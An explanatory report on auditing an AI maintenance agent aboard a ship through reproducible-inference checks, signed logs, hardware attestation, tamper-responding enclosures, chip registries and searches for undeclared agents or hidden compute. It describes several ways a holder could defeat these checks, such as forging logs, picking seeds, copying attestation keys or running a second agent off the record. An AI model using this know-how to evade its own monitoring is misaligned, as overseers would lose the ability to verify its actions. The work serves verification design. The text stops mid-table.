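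*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different outputs, even though random sampling was off. *Hawkeye* (2026) likewise points out that if an auditor repeats a GPU's calculation on an ordinary processor, a mismatch does not prove that anything was wrong.

Cankaya found that most of this apparent randomness disappears if the auditor knows enough about the original run. With ordinary inference software on Nvidia GPUs, repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit when five things stayed the same:

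- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, including their compression
- the way the work was divided among GPUs
- the software versions
- the number of requests processed together

This should be easier on the workstation than on a busy server, since the workstation has a fixed configuration and usually handles one request at a time. One exception relevant to local devices was that some routines for compressed weights added the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finished, and their output varied from run to run. One compressed version of Qwen3 8B gave repeatable results with one routine for compressed weights but not with another. The certifier should therefore choose a repeatable routine and include it in the measurement.

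The inspector may not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a 4-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. It does not yet imitate other manufacturers' chips or support "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

Other researchers change the original calculation to make it easier to repeat. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, but only for the model's large matrix multiplications. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses whole numbers, which need no rounding when added, so the log could contain a simple hash of each output. As with FlashProve, the certifier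 would have to test the whole-number version itself.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss of speed at 61.5% for one set of routines that give the same result however many requests run together, falling to about 34% after later improvements, but Cankaya gives about 20% for the original routines. The ship could avoid this slowdown by processing one request at a time.

The search that finds passages in the engine manuals may also be hard to repeat. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) examined systems that answer questions from documents offline, and none of the software setups it measured was repeatable to the last bit under all the conditions tested. The log should store the passages the agent received, so the inspector does not have to repeat the search.

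### Allowing for small differences

If exact repetition is impossible, the inspector can check whether the differences are small enough to have a harmless cause. DiFR does this with a shared seed. The software uses the seed to generate random noise, adds it to the score of every possible next token, and picks the token with the highest total. The inspector's computer repeats the calculation and measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest one. If the highest total is 7.31 for "urgent" and the recorded token, "routine", has 7.29, rounding could explain the gap, but if "routine" has 2.10, the gap probably has another cause.

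Honest runs agreed on more than 98% of tokens. The check is also faster than writing the text, often by three to five times, because the model can process a finished answer all at once. Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, each in nine setups, with about a million tokens per setup. They measured accuracy on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), while allowing at most 1% false alarms.

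| Deviation from the declared setup | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | Above 0.999 within 300 tokens |
| Wrong seed | High accuracy after 100 to 500 tokens |
| Compressed working memory | Usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens |
| Slightly more random choice of tokens | Unreliable for the largest model if the GPUs differed |

The last result improved when both sides used the same hardware and software, so the inspector has good reason to bring a matching machine. Even with the best detection rates, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three alarms in 300 checks of an honest log, so the inspector should examine flagged entries more closely before accusing anyone.

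DiFR averages over many tokens, so it is much better at detecting a substituted model than a single altered word. Checking the largest gap in each entry would help, unless the model had almost generated the false word anyway. A variant that compares the model's internal values needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. This variant is less useful on the ship, because the holder could write a false work order, run it through the genuine model and record the matching values.

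The holder must not be able to choose the seed either. It could try thousands of seeds until the approved model happened to write "routine", and the re-run would then match. The certifier could prevent this by fixing the seeds before the voyage. A re-run also cannot detect a false input. If someone warmed a cold sensor or disconnected a hot one, the approved model would give the same wrong answer in the re-run.

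Inspectors can also use stored records to check changes to the model itself. *ReplayAudit* (2026) checks fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, by keeping sealed records and repeating selected training steps. It reproduced all 2,100 evaluated steps exactly on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and raised no false alarms on 15,000 clean records. An agent that adjusted its own weights while offline at sea would need a check like this.

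### Recorders in law and arms control

Several laws already require machines to keep records for later inspection, and researchers proposed something similar for autonomous weapons in 2013.

| Recorder | What it stores | Who may open it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for cars that keep their own lane | When the system took or returned control, made an emergency manoeuvre or failed | Whoever national law allows | Camera images and the reasons for ordinary steering |
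| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Events that help to identify risks and monitor a high-risk system | The provider and user, and authorities on a reasoned request | A list of the records that would settle a particular claim |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Interventions and new versions of safety software; safety decisions of self-evolving systems | National authorities on a reasoned request, to check conformity | Most ordinary operation |
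| Gubrud and Altmann's proposal for autonomous weapons | What the operator saw, who gave the order and what it was | The state, and a treaty organisation that asks to see a record | Any attack that the state does not record |

The car recorder stores only a few kinds of event, so it can cover months of driving with little memory. The regulation requires room for at least 2,500 events. The maintenance agent would fill that space in twelve and a half days if each of its actions counted as an event. The recorder can show whether the driver or the system was in control at the time of a crash, but not why the system failed to brake.

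Article 12 covers far more kinds of system but is less specific. Zhao notes that it requires automatic logging without specifying which records would settle a given claim or what should write them. It also does not require a hash chain or a second record. Technical standards may fill some of this gap, but the main international and European ones were still awaiting final approval in September 2026. The logging requirement takes effect with the Act's other high-risk requirements, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. Providers and users must then keep any logs they control for at least six months.

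The Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires manufacturers to make logs of software interventions available for five years and data on the safety decisions of self-evolving systems for one year. It was due to apply from January 2027, but the EU amended it in July 2026 through the law that also postponed the AI Act's duties. The regulation excludes machinery on seagoing ships, so it would not cover the maintenance agent.

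*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes a way for states to prove, without revealing military secrets, that a human ordered each attack. The state would keep the full record and give the treaty organisation only a hash. If the organisation later had doubts about an attack, it could ask for the record and use the hash to check that nobody had changed it. A shipping company could protect its commercial secrets in the same way. In both cases, the hash cannot show whether the record's owner left events out.

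Larger ships also carry a voyage data recorder, which stores data such as the ship's position, engine orders and bridge conversations, and keeps a copy in a capsule built to survive a sinking. With a suitable connection, the recorder could hold the latest hash of the AI agent's log, although it was not designed for AI agents.

### Storage and privacy

Text takes up little space. If each action involves 4,096 tokens of about four bytes each, the voyage produces about 100 megabytes of text. The compact record of internal values used in DiFR's hardest test took 7.25 bytes per token, which would add about 180 megabytes. Storing the full values from one layer of a typical model would take about 200 gigabytes. Raw sensor data can also take up a lot of space. A vibration sensor that takes 10,000 two-byte readings a second fills 52 gigabytes in 30 days. The company may want to keep those readings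 anyway, to check whether the agent's input was true.

The sensitivity of the records is a bigger problem than their size. They may reveal which engineer dismissed an alarm, when crew members were working and what they typed to the agent. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents by default and lets the operator disclose individual events, so an inspector could check the chain without reading everything. The inspector would have to choose which entries to decrypt, since the operator could otherwise disclose only harmless ones.

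*aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted text after a set period but keeps each entry's hash and outcome, so the chain stays intact. It records the erasure as a new entry. If the hash covers a short, predictable message such as "no action needed", anyone could hash that phrase and look for a match, unless the software had added a secret random number before hashing.

After erasure, the inspector can also no longer rerun the model, because a hash does not contain the input. The records therefore have to be kept until the voyage and any dispute about it are over. Vinjam and Narukulla suggest at least one year for a workstation shared by a team and seven for one shared by a department. Zhao recommends that the second party keep only the fields needed for the agreed verdict. For the claim about hot bearings, those would be the temperatures and the times of work orders, but not the crew's conversations.

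## When the holder of the device is the adversary

Every check on the ship's agent depends on a private key inside a chip. If the shipping company could copy that key, it could sign a valid quote for an agent that never ran and a fabricated log of its actions. How hard the key is to copy depends partly on the chip and partly on who has physical access to it.

Vendors built today's TEEs mainly for cloud computing. Gloria Z explains that the original aim was to keep out system administrators, who control the operating system but attack through software. Locked cages and cameras deter people from touching the machine. A Google data centre has armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses TEEs. The essay points out that an ordinary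 quote identifies a machine's hardware and software but not who has custody of it, so a server in a basement can produce the same quote as one in a guarded data centre.

Any guard on the ship would work for the company, which is the party under suspicion. The company has the workstation to itself for 30 days, so it can open the case in private and try again next month if the attempt fails. Research on local devices may leave this situation out. For example, *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes how to protect AI models on devices outside the data centre, but excludes physical attacks that require invasive access to the hardware.

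### Three kinds of holder

Ansari argues that calling hardware "tamper-proof" means little without specifying who might tamper with it, and distinguishes between commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states. A ship's inspector also has to consider companies that mean no harm but maintain their machines poorly. The table adapts Ansari's scheme to the ship.

| Holder | What the inspector should assume | What might be enough |
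|---|---|---|
| Careless firm | It skips updates, leaves debugging on, shares passwords and breaks a seal during a repair | Measured boot, expiry dates and routine inspection |
| Determined company | It alters the software first, then pays a specialist to attack the hardware if the savings justify it | Hardware that erases its keys when opened, seals, surprise inspections and heavy fines |
| State | It has specialised laboratories, influence over chip vendors and the chance to alter a chip before delivery | No single measure; perhaps open designs, chip inspection and keys from several countries |

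Ansari expects commercial companies to attack mostly through software, which signed firmware and secure boot can largely prevent, and better-funded groups to carry out selective physical attacks. This now seems to understate the risk of physical attacks by companies, because in autumn 2025 researchers broke widely used TEEs with about $1,000 of equipment.

Ansari's standard for companies is that cheating should cost more than complying. Suppose an altered agent would save the shipping company $50,000 in repairs, and the attack would cost $1,000 for equipment and $10,000 for a specialist. The company would gain $39,000. If inspectors had a 20% chance of detecting the attack, the fine would have to exceed $195,000 to make it unprofitable. A company with many ships could also reuse the equipment.

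When the adversary is a state, Ansari is partly reassured by scale, because even a capable laboratory could not plausibly alter thousands of chips one at a time. Petrie similarly designed an off-switch to prevent the unauthorised use of at least 10,000 chips, with a secret billion-dollar project as the main adversary. This reasoning works for data centres, but someone who wants to falsify the record of one voyage needs to compromise only one machine.

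### What researchers broke in 2025 and 2026

| Finding | Guarantee that failed | Access needed | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | That an SGX quote comes from genuine, protected software | Physical access to an older Intel server | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | The protection that SGX gives a program | Physical access to an older Intel server | Intel: out of scope |
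| TEE.fail, October 2025 | The secrecy of keys protected by Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access to a newer server | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Eclypsium, October 2026 | That a model runs with unaltered weights | Access to a server's management hardware, with some protections off | Nvidia: already known, and existing protections can block it |

The 2025 attacks all involved the connection between a processor and its memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) said that the latest attack did not change the company's position on physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that the company planned no mitigations. Both replies are consistent with what the vendors had promised. But if the shipping company replaced its workstation with a TEE server, the inspector would be relying on a protection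 that the vendor does not claim to provide.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail researchers forged an attestation quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. According to the essay, no update can fix the weakness, so it will last as long as the hardware does. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys can also undermine Nvidia's protected GPU mode, allowing AI workloads to run without any TEE protection. When the attack became public, The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory, and reported that software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

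Eclypsium, a company that sells hardware security products, showed that tampering with a server can change a model's answers without the user noticing. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, an altered model told someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Nvidia helped with the demonstration, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). An Nvidia spokesperson nevertheless told CNN that the company had found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections could block the attack. Two independent experts considered the findings credible, but one said the attack was fundamentally the same as others of its kind, which partly supports Nvidia's reply.

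One possible route was through a data processing unit, the type of chip that runs Nvidia's monitoring system Sentry. An attacker who gains control of a chip that can monitor the rest of a server may also be able to use it to change that server. On the ship, the change would be in memory, so the files on disk would still match the manifest.

The engine-room workstation has only a TPM, so the TEE findings do not affect it directly. But Russinovich and Kelly, writing for Microsoft in 2022, noted that physical attackers had historically been able to target the connection between a separate TPM chip and the processor to falsify measurements or steal secrets. Microsoft, Google, Infineon and Intel therefore started Project Kirkland, which uses firmware updates to authenticate and encrypt that connection. The certifier could require this protection or a TPM built into the processor.

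### Enclosures, seals and inspection

A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows that somebody has opened it, while a *tamper-responding* one detects the opening and acts at once. Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that evidence of tampering is enough to check claims about past use, provided that someone inspects the device. Guarantees about future use need a response, because the owner might not care about being caught. On the ship, a seal might be enough for the records that the inspector reads in port. It would not protect the key that controls the cooling valve, because the holder could misuse the key weeks before anyone saw the broken seal.

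In one tamper-responding design, a fine electrical mesh surrounds the device, and sensors detect any break in it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. When the sensors detect a break, the device can erase its keys or permanently disable the chip. For the gateway, erasing the key to the valve is the better choice, because heat or vibration in the engine room might set off a false alarm. The valve would then need manual control until the ship reached port, but the gateway would still be usable.

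Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest physical security rating under the FIPS 140 standard. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Even so, they think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Such a device could therefore protect the gateway's key from most companies, but perhaps not from a state.

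Enclosing the whole workstation would be harder. A large AI accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure would need openings for air or liquid. A failed fan might also force someone to open the enclosure, and the inspector would then have to decide whether the repair was genuine.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends developing a *secure weight module* to resist the most capable attackers. The module would store a model's weights and run all of the model's computation inside one tamper-resistant boundary, with a minimal interface to the outside. If built, it could protect the maintenance agent's model, but the prompt, tools and manuals might still be on an ordinary computer.

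Seals are much cheaper, but attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War designs. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining several kinds of protection and adding cameras, as nuclear inspectors do. On the ship, the cameras would belong to the holder, so the inspector would have to rely on the seals. The inspector should apply each seal personally, photograph it, and keep the photos ashore.

Inspecting a random sample of ships, like sampling a log, works best against widespread tampering. If a company had tampered with 20 of its 200 ships, an inspector who examined 30 at random would have about a 97% chance of choosing at least one of them. If it had tampered with only one ship, the chance would be 15%. The inspector would also have to recognise the tampering.

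### Who vouches for the key

An enclosure protects a key already in the device. The inspector also has to know where the key came from, and normally relies on the vendor's certificate for that. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a device's key or can certify a new one could produce valid attestations without the chip.

Someone with access to the vendor's certifying key could create a new key pair on a laptop, certify it as belonging to a TPM, and sign a quote with the approved register values and the inspector's nonce. The certificates, signature, nonce, log and reference values would all be correct, even though the machine they describe would not exist.

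The inspector's record of the workstation's own key would expose this fraud, but it does not help if someone else has a copy of the private key. The Ritual employee's essay suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for the processors they sell, and that a government could compel them to hand over keys. The essay calls this speculative, but the inspector cannot rule it out by examining the workstation.

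To avoid relying on one organisation's list of genuine keys, Petrie and Aarne propose that several parties watch the chips being made and each publish its own table of the devices' public keys. Outsiders could compare the tables and treat any key that appeared in only one as suspect. Nvidia already supports a similar local check for machines without a network, so an inspector could carry the tables on a laptop. The tables would expose keys added later for machines that don't exist, but not a secret copy of a genuine key.

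A *physically unclonable function*, or PUF, addresses the problem of copies. Manufacturing leaves small random differences between chips that are meant to be identical. A PUF measures these differences and calculates a key from them whenever the chip needs it, so the chip need not store the key and the vendor need not choose it. An enclosure can also supply a key, derived from the electrical properties of a mesh in its wall. Cutting the wall changes those properties and destroys the key, even if the device has no battery.

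According to Petrie and Aarne, calculating a PUF's key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The key must also be present in the chip while in use, and a sophisticated attacker might read it then. Destroying the key stops the device only if the device needs something that the key unlocks. On the ship, for example, the gateway could use the PUF key to encrypt the key to the valve. Somebody would still have to record which public key came from which gateway, because the PUF alone doesn't let an outsider verify this.

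The most ambitious work is some way off. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a PUF-based signing device as a four-year programme and a complete open TEE as still needing a feasibility study.

### Can outsiders examine the chip?

Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem in using TEEs to govern AI. Users cannot see how a chip was designed, made or delivered, so they cannot check many of the vendor's security claims. The essay treats most known attacks as fixable through years of testing and redesign, but does not settle who should create and certify the keys.

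Its preferred remedy is open hardware. OpenTitan is an open design for a root-of-trust chip, and Chromebooks already include open security hardware of this sort. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is an open root of trust that manufacturers can build into processors and GPUs. It gives the chip an identity, measures its configuration, checks its firmware and signs attestations. Anyone can check the design for mistakes or hidden functions. But the rest of the processor may remain secret, and an open root of trust would not by itself have prevented TEE.fail, which exploited a weakness in how memory is protected.

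A reader who commented on Gloria Z's essay was less concerned about publishing designs than about whether vendors made them easy to check. The reader argued that any effective regulation would need a new law, which could require vendors to show their designs to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement. The reader also thought that hardware would be easier to audit than Linux because its design is much simpler.

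Confidential audits would probably be quicker to arrange than a fully open processor. But Gloria Z had already observed that giving an auditor access to a factory only transfers trust to the auditor. That may be acceptable for the ship, since the inspector already trusts a certifier to test the agent. Two rival states would be less likely to accept the same auditor. A country with power over the vendor would also have to pass the law, and that may not be the country where the ship is registered or inspected.

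Neither an open design nor an audit proves that the factory made the chip as designed, so somebody has to examine finished chips. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes an on-chip monitor to detect attacks on a model's weights, acknowledges that a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture could bypass any monitor on the chip.

One method is to scan a random sample of chips and compare them with the published design. Another is to use FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits are configured after manufacture. Their regular structure may make irregularities easier to find. The buyer can also choose among several equivalent configurations, so the factory cannot easily predict where to hide a malicious circuit.

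Random scans are good at detecting a change to a whole production run, but they would probably miss a single altered chip that a state had made for one ship. To find it, the inspector would have to examine the chip in the workstation without damaging it. Researchers are developing a technique for this, called IRIS, as part of the same long-term effort as the PUF signing device.

### Attestations from two vendors

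A verifier could also require statements from two chips made by different vendors, so that one stolen key would not be enough for a forgery. Gloria Z notes that the parties to a treaty would probably not accept vendors from a single country as the only source of trust.

Petrie and Aarne describe a stronger version, in which processors from different manufacturers run the same instructions and compare their results. Three processors allow a majority vote. The table assumes an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each chip, an uncompromised chip has a 1% chance of wrongly failing its check, and these events are independent.

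| Rule | Chance that a forgery passes | Chance that an honest machine fails |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 5% | 1% |
| Both of two chips | 0.25% | 2% |
| Any two of three chips | 0.7% | 0.03% |

Requiring certification from both chips in a pair gives the best protection against forgery, but it doubles the false alarms, and a saboteur would need to disable only one chip to stop the agent. Three chips reduce both risks. But TEE.fail showed that the assumption that chips fail independently can be wrong, because the same attack worked on Intel's and AMD's processors. Using two vendors helps most when their products differ in design as well as brand.

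The two chips also have to check the same thing. If the workstation's TPM reports the agent's software and a chip in the gateway reports the gateway's software, a forger can still hide an altered agent by compromising only the TPM. Three small processors could easily repeat the gateway's check on a valve command, but running a 70-billion-parameter model three times would take much more computation.

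### After a key leaks

When a device's key leaks, an ordinary revocation tells verifiers to stop trusting it. Recovery also requires a new key that they have reason to trust. For a fleet at sea, this involves several steps:

1. The certifier establishes which key leaked and the earliest date on which it could have happened.
2. Every inspector's computer and every gateway receives an instruction to reject that key.
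3. The workstation creates a new key inside its chip.
4. Somebody other than the holder confirms, in person, that the new public key came from that workstation.
5. The certifier seals the encrypted weights and the gateway's permissions to the new key, after checking the software and the enclosure.

The fourth step cannot rely on the old key, because a thief could use that key to approve a replacement of their own. Suppose the problem affects 200 ships that each call at a port every 30 days, with arrivals spread evenly. By the time the last ship arrived, the agents would have taken about 600,000 actions under untrusted keys. If inspectors could handle only four ships a day, the work would take at least 50 days, and some ships would have to sail again with the old key or without the agent.

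A copied key also makes old records doubtful, because the holder can write a false log for a voyage long past and use the key to sign matching quotes. The inspector should treat any log signed with that key as unverified, even if it appears to predate the leak, unless somebody ashore received its hash before the leak.

If the vendor's certifying key leaks, every device that relies on it needs a new certificate, and every verifier needs a new vendor key. The gateway at sea must be able to tell the real replacement from a forgery, so it needs a separate recovery key from the start. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, suggest that a secure processor accept updates only if enough members of a fixed group have signed them. If three of five members had to sign, for example, a thief with one stolen key could not authorise a false update, and the group could still issue genuine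 updates after losing a key.

Intel has specified a way to replace the identity of some processors as part of Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular machine. A factory reset gives the processor a new identity and invalidates statements about the old one. According to the Ritual employee's essay, Intel had not yet released the tools for this, and AMD had announced no equivalent. For the ship, the certifier would have to sign the statement, because a statement of custody from the shipping company would not make the inspector more confident.

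A new identity is enough if the old key leaked through a software flaw that has since been patched. If it leaked because of a permanent hardware weakness, as with TEE.fail, the holder could extract the new key the same way on the next voyage. The company would then have to replace the processor or install it in a tamper-responding enclosure before the inspector could rely on its quotes again.

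## Agents that run on uncertified hardware

Attestation can prove that an approved agent ran, but it cannot rule out that others ran too. Suppose that nobody has copied the key of an engine room's workstation, the attestation quote is genuine and the log has no gaps. An inspector then has good evidence that the approved maintenance agent ran there. But the chief engineer may also have a laptop running a different agent, which read the same vibration data all month and told the crew which repairs to skip.

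An inspector can check whether the work an operator declares took place and followed the rules. The inspector also needs an upper limit on the computing the operator did not declare. Gloria Z calls this the problem of completeness and lists it among the problems for which nobody has a settled design.

### Where an undeclared agent can run

A server usually runs a hypervisor, a program that divides it into several virtual machines. The operator can start the approved agent in one confidential virtual machine and an unapproved agent in another. The hardware isolates the two, so the approved agent cannot detect the unapproved one, and its attestation covers only its own virtual machine.

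The ship's workstation has a small advantage here, because the TPM's measurements start with the firmware and cover the whole computer. If the kernel also records every program it loads, a second agent will leave an entry in the log. But the holder could boot another operating system from a USB stick, run the second agent there, and restart the approved operating system before reaching port. The only trace might be the TPM's restart count.

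On a larger site, the operator can leave some of its computing capacity out of its declarations. Gloria Z's example is a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, whose operator hides 1% of the total:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ hidden operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The 10²⁴ operations figure is a threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Gloria Z rounds the result to about 100 days and calls the estimate very rough. The calculation assumes that the GPUs always run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, which is more typical of training, the hidden chips would need about 290 days.

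Running agents takes far less computation than training a model. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations per token, or two for each weight. Even at a tenth of their full speed, the hidden GPUs could process about 70,000 tokens a second. If each action takes 4,096 tokens, they could run about 7,500 agents that act as often as the one on the ship.

Outside any declared site, anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and run it on a computer that provides no attestation. The main limit is memory. At 4 bits per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes. The ship's 35-gigabyte model would fit in the main memory of a desktop computer with 64 gigabytes. The desktop would be slow because it has to read all the weights from memory for every token it generates. If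 its memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second, it can generate at most about three tokens a second. If each action takes 500 output tokens, it could still complete the ship's 200 daily actions in about ten hours.

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. It also estimated that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Both estimates are more than a year old, so the gap may have changed. They also rest mainly on benchmark scores, and the gap may be wider for long agent tasks.

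Ansari's *Beyond Training* used evidence from commercial providers to rate twenty methods of governing models while they run, and treated local use as a gap in the methods' coverage. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model, although controls outside it may survive.

### Looking for hidden computation

An inspector could find a second agent on a known machine by comparing the machine's total computation with its declared work. The ship's log of 6,000 actions, at 4,096 tokens each, accounts for about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. If a counter in the GPU showed 5 × 10¹⁸, the inspector would ask what the other 1.6 × 10¹⁸ were for. Processors already have performance counters that could supply such a total, but the holder must not be able to reset them. The inspector would also need to rerun a sample of the declared work,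 because the holder could overstate it to cover the hidden work. Gloria Z warns that detailed counters can also leak secrets, as the CounterSEVeillance attack has shown.

A *memory-residency challenge* tests what a machine holds in its memory. The inspector's device requests a quick calculation on a randomly chosen part of the model's weights and times the reply. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives 70 to 200 nanoseconds for a read from a server's own memory and 1,000 to 2,000 for a fetch from another server, so a late reply suggests that the weights were somewhere else.

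The same method can show that there is no room for a second model. If the ship's GPU has 48 gigabytes of memory and the approved weights take up 35, the other 13 could hold a second model with 20 billion parameters. The inspector's device could write random data into the memory that the approved agent does not need, then request randomly chosen pieces of it. A holder who had overwritten the data with a second model could not supply them.

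So far, this is mostly a proposal. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's, and most earlier methods need the device right beside the memory. A challenge also covers only the moment it arrives. A device on the ship would have to send challenges at unpredictable times throughout the voyage, because a single check in port would miss a model that the holder had already deleted.

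Power and network measurements need less access to the machine. Training a model produces different power and network patterns from ordinary use, and Cankaya cites a demonstration in which a language model told the two apart using readings such as power, temperature and memory use. Small amounts of hidden work are much harder to find. If each of the 10,000 GPUs draws 700 watts, the site's chips use 7 megawatts and the hidden 1% uses 70 kilowatts, which normal changes in workload could easily mask. A laptop on the ship might draw 60 watts, less than many light fittings.

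### Registries and location checks

These methods all assume that the inspector knows where the chips are. A registry of who has each chip could help, and the proposed US Chip Security Act would allow one for exported AI chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the act offered to the House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. The department could require regular on-site audits, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or location checks over a network.

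In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip is within 100 kilometres. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem closer, unless somebody has copied the chip's signing key to a nearer machine. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

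The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had approved its inclusion in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. But they had not released the final text, and Congress still had to vote. Under Huizenga's version, the Commerce Department would then have up to a year to introduce the requirement.

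The chip industry's trade association had called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software assesses location from server data and signal delays. It already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalties.

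Huizenga's text leaves large gaps in coverage because it exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres, as well as every chip inside the United States. The ship's workstation GPU and the engineer's laptop would probably both be exempt. Nvidia's software sends its data to the company's cloud, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), so a disconnected machine cannot report. The article adds that a chip's location does not show who is using it, since a customer abroad can rent it remotely.

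Some chips are already outside any such system. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes market vendors in Shenzhen openly selling Nvidia H100s that US export rules control. Audits might reveal that a registered chip is missing, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides for "periodic" rather than random inspections. An operator who knew the date could remove incriminating hardware beforehand. Rehman has no legal training and was reading an earlier draft, but Huizenga's version also uses the word "periodic".

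### MIRI's design for rival states

Cankaya's paper, a working draft that MIRI published, tries to solve the completeness problem for whole data centres. It assumes that the operator and the verifier are hostile states and that neither trusts the other's chips. Instead of asking the AI chips what they did, the verifier records everything that enters or leaves a group of servers:

1. An optical splitter copies all the traffic on the servers' outside connection to a simple device called a tap. The tap hashes the traffic, and only the hashes leave the building.
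2. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it, along with a list of the work it belongs to.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated, air-gapped room in the same data centre.
4. At least three separate computers in the room rerun the recorded work and check it against the agreed rules. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last.
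5. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides can see exactly what it contains.

An undeclared agent needs instructions, and its results are of little use unless they leave the building. Both would have to cross the tap, and the operator would need to explain them as part of some declared work. A cheater could try to send them by radio or through the power lines instead. Cankaya aims to keep these routes below about a thousand bits a second, which would be too slow for most large-scale hidden work, rather than to block them entirely.

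The design avoids the dependence on a chip vendor's keys that weakens attestation. Both sides have to inspect only simple optical parts, such as the splitter, which can be two glass fibres fused together. But the design depends on cameras or guards to watch who enters the data centre and what they touch, and on sensors to detect suspicious radio signals. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Many of the parts are already on sale, but nobody has built and tested the complete system.

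False alarms are a serious objection, which Cankaya calls "the attribution problem". If a hash does not match, the operator may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it checked five million a day and one honest workload in a million failed, it would raise five false alarms daily. Treating each one as a treaty violation would soon destroy the agreement, but if the verifier got used to dismissing them, a cheater could pass off a real violation as a fault.

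Cankaya suggests testing the system first to learn which false alarms are typical. The two sides would also agree in advance on an investigation that reveals information in stages until it can establish whether the cause was error or malice. Cankaya leaves the content of that investigation open and asks experts in weapons inspection for advice. Until someone works out those details, the system could detect a mismatch but not settle how either state should respond.

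### Why the search fails for one laptop or drone

A data centre has a fixed address, a large power supply and a limited number of cables, all of which an undeclared laptop lacks. The laptop may also never send anything over a network, because the model, its data and its user can all be in the same place. A drone can also carry its own sensors, battery and motors.

| Method | What it needs | Problem with one disconnected device |
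|---|---|---|
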